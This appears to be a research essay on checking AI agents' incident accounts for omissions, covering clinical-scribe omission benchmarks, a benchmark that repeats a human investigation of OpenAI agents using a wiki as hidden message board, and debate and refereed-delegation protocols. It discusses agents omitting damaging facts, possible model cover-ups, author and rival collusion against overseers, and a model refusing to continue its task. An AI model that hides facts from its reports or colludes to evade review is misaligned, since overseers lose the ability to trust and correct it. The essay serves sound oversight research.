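At ten seconds per pair, one person would need nearly 160,000 years without a break. A language model is faster, but checking every pair would still be expensive. By Solberg's figures, running a model once on the whole log, in 40,000 prompts of 25 entries each, costs about $39. Each prompt contains 300 pairs, so covering every pair would take at least 1.7 billion prompts and cost about $1.6 million. There are about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ possible groups of three entries.

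When entries matter in combination, a verifier has to make more judgements but no more queries, because once it has read all million entries it has seen both halves of every pair. Counting queries therefore understates the work.

Random sampling does much worse with pairs than with single entries, because the sample has to include both halves. For a sample of 3,000 entries, the chance of this is about

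> (3,000 / 1,000,000)² = 9 in a million

compared with 3,000 in a million for a single entry. An even chance of catching both halves takes a sample of about 71% of the record.

Reviewers can reduce the work by comparing only entries that name the same file, folder, account or address. If each entry shares a name with 20 others, 10 million pairs remain. This method would catch the contractor's access, since both entries name the temporary folder. But if an agent had renamed the folder on Wednesday, the two entries would share no name, and the reviewer would need the renaming entry to connect them.

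### Grading importance with a written rubric

In an August 2026 preprint, Fox and colleagues tested whether AI models agree about what is important. The preprint is about AI scribes, programs that turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a draft clinical note. The study comes from Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, and recommends a method the researchers designed themselves.

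Two versions of the same model graded 171 details from medical consultations as critical, supporting or peripheral. They gave the same grade 66% of the time, but two graders who both use one grade often will agree fairly often by chance. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two models had a kappa of 0.177, which implies that chance would have given them about 59% agreement. Most of the disagreement went in one direction. Of 52 details that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical.

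The researchers then wrote a rubric that grades each detail by what would follow if the note got it wrong. A detail is critical if an error in it would plausibly lead a competent doctor to act differently, or would remove a safety net or create a hidden risk. It is supporting if an error would only weaken the note as a record, and peripheral otherwise. Two models from different families used this rubric to grade 683 details, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.662.

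The comparison overstates the rubric's effect because the models and the details had also changed. When the researchers applied the rubric in their original, harder set-up, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56, still a large improvement over 0.177.

Better agreement doesn't show that the grades are right, since a rubric can lead every grader to the same mistake. This rubric also made graders more likely to call a detail critical. Models from one family rated 64% of a set of details as critical with the rubric and 51% without it. A physician on the research team later reviewed ten facts that an AI auditor had graded as critical under the same rubric. The physician agreed with only one of those grades in a quick blind review, and with six after considering more of the context.

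The choice of standard can affect the findings more than the notes themselves do. In a companion study of three commercial scribes, changing the standard raised the share of notes with something to report from 27.8% to 96.5%.

The managers could write a similar rubric, for example by asking whether they would have delayed the release if they had known about an entry. The deletion of nine failing tests would clearly count as critical. If they published the rubric with the account, readers could at least tell whether a dispute was about the standard or about what the account left out.

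### Finding missing lines with the original at hand

Some tests of AI reviewers avoid the question of importance. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave language models a text and a copy with about 10% of its lines missing, and asked them to list the missing lines. The 4,302 cases used poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The two texts in each case averaged only about 5,000 tokens combined, and an ordinary file-comparison program could easily do the task.

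The researchers scored the answers with F1, a measure that combines the share of missing lines the model listed with the share of listed lines that were missing. A model that copied the whole poem would list every missing line but score badly. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extra reasoning, averaged 71.2%. No model scored above 40% on the code changes.

The researchers also tested three of the models on a version with lines inserted instead of removed. The models scored nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Their scores on omissions were lower by an average of 56.9%. They also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a single omission would be especially hard to find.

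Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to the others. Attention works by matching against words that are present, and a missing line leaves nothing to match. When the researchers put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by an average of 35.7%. This fits their explanation, although a marker also simply shows where a line is missing. The managers could not use this method, because only someone who already knew what the account omitted could place the markers correctly.

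These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better on the same test. But in 2026, Fox and colleagues still found a difference between additions and omissions in models that included Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their task is also closer to checking an account, because the reviewer compares a short note with a long transcript instead of comparing two nearly identical texts.

### 500 pairs of clinical notes

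Fox and colleagues needed notes with a known gap to measure how often reviewers notice omissions. They first considered notes that clinicians had written for two public collections of practice consultations. An AI audit found that all 98 of these notes differed from their transcripts in some way that mattered, with an average of 7 to 11 errors or gaps per note. A reviewer that checked an AI-written note against one of these would therefore have been relying on a faulty reference.

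The researchers therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript, corrected the note to match, and made a copy with one change. This gave 500 pairs of notes. The copy is missing a fact in 298 pairs and has an added or altered fact in the other 202. None of the consultations involved real patients.

Removing a fact was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the note. Of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, 55 failed a later check, mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. The final set includes some pairs in which part of the fact remains or the note repeats it under another heading.

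Eight AI reviewers then read the notes alongside the transcripts. They differed in three ways:

- The instructions asked only whether the transcript supported everything in the note, or also whether anything important was missing.
- The reviewer answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10.
- The researchers used one answer, or combined eight.

For each pair, the researchers checked whether the reviewer gave the flawed note a worse score than the correct one, and counted a tie as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The eight reviewers scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The reviewer that reached 0.63 had explicit instructions to look for missing information.

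These scores also overstate how well the reviewers would do for the managers, because they come from comparing two versions of the same note. The managers have only one report and no perfect copy to compare it with. When the reviewers judged each note alone, the best of those that gave a score flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the correct ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A reviewer that answered yes or no flagged 42.3% of the notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of the correct ones.

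The researchers had the eight reviewers answer without extended reasoning, to reflect the cost and speed that companies usually accept. On a smaller set of 151 pairs, allowing one reviewer much more reasoning raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. Its score on added and altered content rose too, so the gap did not close. With a minimal reasoning allowance, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.68 on omissions and 0.96 on added or altered content. It flagged 19.9% of the notes with an omission and only 2.1% of the correct ones. Current models can find some omissions without special help, but they miss most.

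### From one universal claim to many presence checks

Better wording and automatic rewriting of the instructions made little difference. Fox and colleagues got better results by replacing the question "Is anything missing?" with a procedure:

1. One model reads only the transcript and lists the medically relevant facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest with the rubric.
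3. A reviewer checks the note for each fact on the list.
4. The procedure flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The researchers also found a single prompt that tells one model to list the facts and then check them. An automatic search had produced this prompt earlier, but it worked well only once they let the model reason enough to follow it.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Correct notes that it flagged |
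|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 10, eight answers combined | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps for listing and checking | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists and checks | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt also costs less, at about 5 cents per note instead of 45, but it returns only a score. The four-step procedure names the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, so anyone can check the note for it.

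Listing helps because "Does the note mention the clindamycin allergy?" gives the reviewer something to search for. The coverage claim becomes two claims, where m is the number of facts on the list:

The note contains facts 1 through m, and this list includes every important fact in the transcript.

The upper line consists of m presence checks on a short text, which language models do well. The lower line is another "for every" claim, like the original, so the procedure has moved the difficulty from the account to the list.

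Moving it is still useful, because the model that makes the list is never given the note, so the note author's choices about what to emphasise or leave out cannot influence the list. The same list can also be used for several notes about one consultation.

The AI-made lists seem to be good for short consultations. Human authors listed 650 facts for invented consultations, and the AI-made lists contained 646 of them, or 99.4%. This figure excludes three of the 30 consultations because their AI-made lists had failed an earlier quality check. The reverse comparison found 13 important facts that the human authors had missed.

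A list for the company's log would be much harder to make, because a model would have to work through the log in pieces. Even with a cryptographic proof that the model had processed every piece, the list could leave out the contractor's access to customer data, because the two entries that reveal it are days apart and could fall in different pieces.

### How the final decision can lose an omission

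The presence checks produce about 38 answers for each note, which the reviewer has to turn into one decision. One method is to calculate the share of facts that the note contains. This share averaged 95.3% for correct notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission, a difference too small to be of much use. On the set of 151 pairs, Fox and colleagues compared this method with the rule that flags a note if any critical fact is absent. When each method flagged 2.1% of correct notes, the share caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission and the rule caught 20.6%, although both used the same answers.

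Managers who receive a score such as "95% coverage" should therefore ask what the other 5% contains. An account could cover 199 of 200 important entries, for a score of 99.5%, and still omit the deletion of the nine tests.

Even with the better rule, a reviewer that finds nothing provides little reassurance. Suppose that one note in three has an omission. Among 300 notes, the four-step procedure would flag about 25 of the 100 with an omission and 5 of the 200 without one. That leaves 270 notes, of which 75 have an omission:

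> Chance of an omission before the review: 100/300 = 33%
>
> Chance of an omission if the review flags nothing: 75/270 = 28%

For the single prompt, the chance falls to 25%. In this example, most notes that either method flags do have an omission, so a flag is informative, but the lack of a flag barely changes the odds that a note has one.

Both methods almost always fail when a fact removed from one part of the note still appears in another. Of 57 such notes, the four-step procedure flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. Arguably nothing is missing from these notes, but in 55 of the 61 cases the researchers built, the surviving mention was under a different heading, so a doctor who looked in the expected place would not find it. The managers would have the same difficulty if the report mentioned the nine deleted tests in a paragraph about disk space.

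The four-step procedure is also poor at noticing additions, because an invented fact does not remove a real one. Its score on added and altered content was 0.66, worse than the score of any of the eight original reviewers. Anyone who uses it needs another reviewer to check the account's stated claims.

### Notes from working products

The four-step procedure has an advantage in this test because the researchers built the 500 pairs in much the same way, by listing facts from the transcript. Fox and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer some evidence against it. A simpler listing method with different instructions did about as well at telling flawed notes from correct ones. A physician also examined ten notes on which the procedure and the best of the eight reviewers disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and sided with the procedure every time. However, the physician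 was a coauthor, and ten notes is a small sample.

The researchers also ran both methods on 261 notes from the three commercial scribes. An earlier investigation had confirmed omissions in 87 of these notes and found no problem in the other 174. The four-step procedure flagged 51.7% of the notes with confirmed omissions and 22.4% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier investigation missed, so the true false-alarm rates could be lower.

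After the researchers adjusted the single prompt's threshold, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5.2% of the others, which is close to its result on the constructed pairs. Each new kind of record needs its own adjustment, which requires a set of accounts already known to be good. The managers would have to produce such accounts for agent logs before relying on the method.

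The extra steps help less when the reviewer is a stronger model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the reviewer, the four-step procedure caught 22.1% of the notes in the smaller set that had an omission, and a single direct question caught 16.5%, with the same rate of false alarms.

### Do people have the same weakness?

Human reviewers also miss many omissions, but perhaps no more often than they miss other errors. In a 2025 study by Biro and co-authors, physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and some of the drafts contained planted mistakes. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the factual errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study for doctors, reports that they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average.

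If this holds more widely, the gap between additions and omissions is a weakness of language models rather than of reviewing in general. But the evidence is thin, because Fox and colleagues did not test people on their own notes, and replying to a patient is a different task from summarising a consultation. By contrast, *For the record*, a review of speech-based note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, concludes from simulation studies that omissions may be especially hard for clinicians to spot, because they have to recognise what is absent instead of correcting what is there.

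How many omissions people find seems to depend on what information they have. The physicians in Biro's study did not have the source document. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who could consult the source found 50.4% of omissions. Radiologists found between 42% and 92% of missing words in X-ray and scan reports, where the rest of the sentence could reveal the gap. Like Biro's physicians, a manager who reads only the report on the payment software has no source to check it against, and nothing in the report's sentences shows that anything is missing.

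### Repeating a human investigation

In September 2026, *How good are slop-vestigators?* introduced MessageBoardAuditBench, a test that comes closer to the managers' situation. It measures how much of a human investigation AI agents can repeat when they start from the same logs. The paper's title adapts a term from Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI and called it a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI agents.

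The human investigators had studied a German wiki that a swarm of OpenAI agents was using as a message board. The benchmark's designers took 40 findings from the investigators' published report and dropped two that the logs alone could not support. They gave twelve models the logs, without the investigators' analysis, and told them to work out what had happened and why. Each model had 10 minutes, 30 minutes or two hours to write a report of 2,500 to 3,000 words.

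Claude Opus 5 had the best average score, 51.5%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 48.6%. Opus 5 sometimes refused to continue, and an older model, Opus 4.8, then took over. This happened in all three of the two-hour runs, so Opus 4.8, which scored 45.9% by itself, contributed to the result. More time usually helped. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% after 10 minutes, 38.8% after 30 minutes and 48.6% after two hours.

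Coverage of the 38 findings makes up 70% of a report's score, and a grade for its opening summary makes up the other 30%, so a score of 51.5% does not mean that the report contained 51.5% of the findings. If the summary earned 70%, a total of 51.5% would correspond to a coverage score of about 44%. An AI grader rates how well the report covers each finding, and anything up to half counts as zero. The designers checked the grader against their own ratings for 30 findings, and 26 agreed to within a tenth. However, they had seen the grader's ratings first, which makes the agreement less convincing.

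The word limit explains some of the missing findings. One reader estimated the human report at 9,000 to 11,000 words, about three times the models' limit. When the designers asked some of the models for a 5,000-word version, GPT-6 Astra's coverage rose by six percentage points, and no other model gained more than three. Astra had apparently discovered facts that it left out of the shorter report. Most of the missing findings were absent from the longer reports too, so the models had either not discovered them or again left them out as unimportant.

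These two causes call for different remedies. Given more space or a better rubric, an author may mention an event that it discovered but judged unimportant. More space will not help if the author never noticed the event.

The 38 findings also reflect one group's opinion about what mattered. A model gets no credit for an important discovery that the human investigators missed, and it loses points for omitting a finding that they included but another reader might not need. Low coverage therefore shows disagreement with the human report. That disagreement is probably a fair sign of omissions here, but not a direct count of them.

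Models from the same company tended to leave out the same thing. OpenAI's models often recognised that a swarm of AI agents might be writing on the wiki, but were much less likely than other models to suggest that the agents came from inside an AI company. To find out whether the models were protecting OpenAI, the designers replaced its name with Anthropic's throughout the logs and changed other clues to match. OpenAI's models still rarely named a company, and the designers found no statistically significant sign of loyalty. In reply to a reader, they put the chance of a deliberate cover-up at about 5%. Whatever the reason, a second OpenAI model would have been a poor check on this part of the first one's report.

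Another reader pointed out that the models received a fixed set of logs, so the benchmark does not test whether they would notice gaps and ask for more, as METR's investigators had to. The designers guess from their own experience that AI agents are not very good at asking for missing information, but they expect models to do well at deciding whether a given finding is true or false. They chose the open-ended task because somebody investigating a new incident doesn't yet have findings to check.

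## Setting a rival to look for omissions

Someone who investigates a new incident has no list of findings to check, but a second AI system can try to supply one. Suppose the managers give the log and the finished account to a rival, a system that gains by showing that the account leaves something out. Checking coverage then becomes a game:

1. The author claims that the account omits nothing important.
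2. The rival searches the log and names entry 639,870.
3. The author replies that the entry is unimportant, or names a claim in the account that reflects it.
4. The managers read the entry and any claim the author named, and decide who is right.

If nothing important is missing, the author can give a good answer to any entry the rival names. If something is missing, the rival can name it, and the author will have no good answer. Either way, the managers read only one entry, and the rival does the work of searching all million.

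The replay argument behind the q/N limit fails here because a dishonest author cannot control the rival's message, which differs between a clean record and a flawed one.

A rival can also name entries that matter only together, such as the two that gave a contractor access to customer data. The managers then only have to read those two entries instead of checking every possible pair.

### Two servers and a referee

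In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum study a client that gives the same calculation to several servers it does not trust. The client learns the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest, even if it doesn't know which one.

Suppose two servers apply a mechanical importance test to the log and count the omissions. One reports 0 and the other reports 1. The client asks both for their running count after entry 500,000. Both report 0, so the disputed entry is in the second half. After entry 750,000, one reports 0 and the other reports 1, so the disputed entry lies between 500,001 and 750,000. About 20 such questions narrow the dispute to entry 639,870, and the client itself applies the test to that entry.

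Most calculations carry more than a running count from one step to the next, so the servers send hashes of the computer's whole state instead. This version is secure as long as nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a billion steps take about 30 rounds. The researchers also built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs and tested it on cloud servers. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), such protocols are simpler and much more efficient than those for a single untrusted server, and competing parties use one of them commercially.

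If both servers report 0, the client accepts this without reading any entry. The result is then only as reliable as the assumption that one of the servers is honest.

### Debates that follow one line of argument

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose a similar contest with a human judge. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the researchers say has to be tested for each kind of task.

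A debate can continue for several moves. Suppose the managers read entry 639,870 and side with the rival. The author then points to an entry in which an agent marked the nine tests as out of date, and the managers change their minds. The rival replies with a later entry, in which the same tests caught a real fault. Because a later reply can reverse the judge's view, Irving and colleagues would end a debate only when one side has nothing more to say that it believes could change the judge's mind, even if the judge already feels sure.

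The managers read only one of the lines of argument the debaters could have pursued. This is enough if both debaters play perfectly, because each would have chosen a better line if it had one. Irving and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time judge could settle any problem in PSPACE with the help of perfect debaters who have unlimited computing power. PSPACE is also the class of problems that have interactive proofs.

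In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits such a judge has to read, including bits of the debaters' messages. In the simplified record, the judge reads 21 bits, 20 for the number of the disputed entry and one for the entry itself. Fewer than 20 would not be enough, because a judge who reads 19 bits, choosing each in light of the earlier ones, can reach at most about 524,000 positions, and any of the million entries could be the omission.

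The method also works for longer calculations. Suppose a mechanical importance test takes a billion logical steps over the whole record. The author writes down the result of every step, and the rival identifies a wrong step by its number, which takes 30 bits. The judge reads that number, the step's result and its two inputs, which total 33 bits. The judge can read so little because the researchers assume that the debaters are all-powerful, so the rival always finds a wrong step if there is one.

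The only experiment in the 2018 proposal tests how well debate copes with selective evidence. Two programs see a handwritten digit, and one argues for the correct digit while the other argues for a wrong one. They take turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few pixels. A debater can't falsify a pixel, but it can choose which ones to show. With six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. With six pixels from a debate, it sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the judge chose between only two digits in the debates instead of ten, although the liar could try all nine wrong answers.

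Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, for example that a 5 was an 8. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest debater therefore could not show that the digit was not an 8 by revealing an empty spot where an 8 has a line.

Rules for debates in words can have the same defect. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates in which the honest side had to pick one of its opponent's claims to dispute. A dishonest debater could exploit this by making only claims that were each true but misleading together. The rival in the payment example would have lost under such rules, because both claims about the tests are true. The researchers therefore also let debaters dispute whether the claims, taken together, support the answer.

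### When people judge what is important

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgement as a black box that gives verdicts without revealing how it reaches them. It notes that the main theorems about interactive proofs and PCPs fail for calculations that consult a black box. Sum-check, for example, needs the value of a polynomial at points such as (7,20), which are not entries in the record, so nobody can ask a manager whether they are important.

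Competition between two provers avoids this problem. One prover writes out its reasoning in full, the other names a step it considers wrong, and a person judges only that step, so the number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is. The honest prover needs little more computing time than the reasoning takes, even if its opponent has unlimited time. *How to Avoid Debate* has since shown that a single prover is enough for some calculations that consult a black box, but its method does not suit cases where a single entry can reverse the verdict.

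The 2023 result assumes that a person with enough time could check all the reasoning, and that the debaters can predict a person's verdict on any step. The company's log meets the first condition, since a person could read it in 2,800 hours. The second is harder to meet, because people disagree about what is important and sometimes judge it wrongly.

In one example from the paper, an AI system leaves a study out of its review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Its instructions tell it to exclude studies with clear flaws, and it estimates a 75% chance that a person would agree that this study is flawed. When the rival objects, human raters examine the study. The system wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise the rival wins.

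This works because the system has to justify each exclusion, which gives the rival a stated claim to attack. The payment report gave no reason for leaving out entry 639,870, so the rival first had to find that entry.

Small differences in judgement can also add up. Suppose that at first nobody would call any of the million entries an omission, and that the chance then rises to one in a million for each entry. The chance that people call at least one of them an omission rises from zero to 63%:

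> 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this sensitivity with a number K, which limits how much the probability of the final answer can change when the judgements change slightly. The number of human judgements their method needs grows with K². For a coverage claim, K can be as large as N, which makes K² a trillion. The managers can avoid this by having a fixed panel rule on each disputed entry by majority vote. If the panel always gives the same verdict on the same entry, the simpler method with a constant number of judgements applies.

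### What an author's silence means

The managers might also try to draw conclusions from what the author leaves out. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, shows that buyers should expect information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

Suppose products vary evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and each seller knows the quality of its product and can prove it. If buyers assumed that a seller who said nothing had an average product, worth 50, every seller with a better one would prove it. The remaining products would average 25, so sellers with products between 25 and 50 would then prove their quality too. This repeats until buyers assume that a silent seller has a product worth 0.

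This argument fails if buyers can't tell whether a seller has anything to disclose, a problem the economist Ronald Dye studied in 1985. Suppose only half of the sellers can prove their product's quality. Some silent sellers then have no proof, and their products are worth 50 on average. Let t be the value that buyers place on a silent seller's product. Sellers with proof stay silent if their product is worth less than t. For every seller without proof, there are t/100 of these, and their products are worth t/2 on average:

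> t = (50 + t/100 × t/2) / (1 + t/100), so t ≈ 41

A seller who can prove a quality of 10 will therefore say nothing, and buyers will value the product at 41.

The managers have the same difficulty as Dye's buyers. They don't know whether an agent deleted any tests during the week, so they can't tell an account that omits a deletion from an account of a week without one.

In 1986, Milgrom and John Roberts considered several informed parties with opposed interests. If one party leaves out a fact, another may gain by revealing it, so the buyer can reach a good decision without working out what each party's silence means. This assumes that some party with a reason to reveal the fact knows it and can prove it. A rival that has to search a million entries may not find the deletion, so the managers also need to know how much they can infer from its silence.

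### What a rival's silence is worth

Irving and colleagues describe a game in which silence is very informative. Two people debate whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to a judge who can't see the picture. If Alice says a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can win by revealing that pixel. If he doesn't, he effectively admits that she is right. The inference is safe because Bob can see the whole picture and knows which pixel to check.

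The managers' rival may overlook an entry. Let p be the probability that the account omits something important, and r the probability that the rival would find such an omission. If the rival reports nothing, the probability of an omission becomes

> p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

With p = 0.2, this gives:

| Chance that the rival finds an omission | Chance of an omission after the rival reports nothing |
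|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 37% | 13.6% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.25% |

The second row corresponds to the best result on constructed omissions in Fox and colleagues' tests of AI reviewers. The rival would have to find about 96% of omissions to bring the remaining risk below 1%.

The managers therefore have to measure what share of omissions the rival finds, for example by deliberately removing facts from an account. Results from debate experiments can't replace this measurement. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) cites three studies from 2023 and 2024 with "some positive signs" that debate between language models makes judgements on standard datasets more accurate. But judges can choose the right answer more often even if the debaters are no better at finding what a long account left out.

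False alarms matter less from a rival than from a reviewer whose verdict is final, because the managers can check the entries a rival names. If the rival names 100 doubtful entries, the managers can read them all in about 17 minutes at ten seconds each. To discourage endless objections, they could charge the rival a small fee for each objection they reject. Barnes and Christiano used a similar rule, under which debaters gave up a little of their score to choose which point to pursue.

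A second rival helps if it can find omissions that the first misses. If each rival independently finds half of all omissions and neither finds one, the risk falls from 20% to 5.9%. If both miss the same omissions, the risk stays at 11.1%, where it was after the first rival found nothing. If one omission in ten escapes every available system, adding rivals can't lower the risk below 2.4%.

### Access, effort and collusion

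The rival needs the same record as the author. If the author supplies a copy without entry 639,870, even an honest and capable rival will find nothing wrong. The managers also need to know that the entries the rival names are genuine. Irving and colleagues point out that two parties can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin. A published hash-tree root solves both problems. The rival can check its copy against the root, and the managers can check each disputed entry if the rival sends it with its path of 20 hashes.

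Whoever runs the rival also needs a reason to search. Suppose the managers hire a company to run it and pay only for confirmed omissions. At Solberg's prices, running a language model over the whole log costs about $39. If an omission exists in one week out of five and the rival finds half of them, the company earns a reward in one week out of ten, so the reward has to exceed $390. If better authors reduce omissions to one week in a hundred, the reward has to exceed $7,800. If the reward is too small, the company does better by not searching, and when it reports nothing, the managers can't tell whether it searched carefully or didn't search at all. Planted omissions help here too, because a rival that doesn't search will miss them.

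*Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, 2019) presents a payment scheme for ordinary calculations, in which two provers bear the cost of computing. Both do best by giving an honest result, and the verifier doesn't have to check either result. This could work for a mechanical test of importance, but a judgement about importance has no single result that both provers could calculate.

The arrangement fails if the author and the rival collude. If both keep quiet about the deletion, the managers see what they would see if the account were complete. Irving and colleagues try to prevent this by making debate a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They argue that perfect players would then have no reason to cooperate, even if they remembered earlier debates. Real AI systems are not perfect players, and their goals may extend beyond the game. The managers should therefore at least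 keep the author and the rival on separate systems, with no shared storage of the kind that OpenAI's agents used.

### Knowing that something is wrong without knowing where

An honest rival may know that an account is wrong but be unable to say where. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem when testing debate with human debaters and judges, mainly on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

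A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so at least one of these claims is false. But an honest debater who could always tell which claim to dispute, however finely the opponent divided the range, could factor the number.

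The honest debater can only say that there is an error somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument. Checking a few steps rarely shows whether an argument is flawed, because nearly all the steps in the flawed argument are correct. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a long argument only if the debaters could find a single flaw in it if there were one, or if it would take many flaws to make the argument wrong.

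The company's log meets the first condition if the rival can judge each entry at a glance, because it can then read all million entries. The log may not meet it if the omission is a combination of entries, because there are too many combinations to check. A rival that has seen many logs might recognise from the overall pattern that the agents were hiding something but be unable to name the entries that prove it.

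In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, the author divides its claim into smaller ones, and the rival only estimates the probability that each is true. The author then picks an estimate it considers too high or too low and says which. The author divides the claim that estimate refers to, and the process repeats until a person can judge what remains. The author scores points for correctly identifying errors in the estimates, with more points for larger errors.

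Suppose one of 100 smaller claims is false and neither side knows which. The rival gives each a 1% chance of being false. Whichever claim the author picks is almost certainly true, so the rival's estimate is off by only one percentage point and the author gains very little. The researchers prove that a rival can make estimates the author can't reliably fault, using computing effort comparable to the author's, so the rival can defeat an obfuscated argument without finding its flaw.

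An honest author can win only if it can answer every smaller claim correctly and the main claim is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have only a small effect on it. If a true claim cannot be divided in a stable way, the method rejects it. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

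The paper's example of a stable claim is that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of them do, this remains true even if a sixth of all the studies turn out to be flawed. A coverage claim is much less stable, because one omission is enough to make it false. Suppose the debaters repeatedly divide a record of 2²⁰ entries in half. At each of the 20 levels, an error in either half makes the combined claim wrong, so a small probability of error in each half can double. In the theorem, the expected score guaranteed to an honest author is then only

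> 1/2²¹ ≈ 1/2,100,000

The rival's estimates must be precise enough for a score this small to distinguish an honest author from a dishonest one. The theorem's bound on the rival's work grows with the square of that precision, so it exceeds four trillion operations before counting other factors. If the rival can judge entries one at a time, reading all million would take far less work.

The same sensitivity matters for plans to use debate as a safety measure. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) outlines how an AI company could argue that a system trained through debate will not sabotage its research. The argument requires that the system has become good at debate, that this makes it mostly honest, that it stays so while in use, and that the setting tolerates some errors. A research programme may tolerate a few false results if others repeat the experiments, but the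 managers who approve the payment software based on one report have less room for error.
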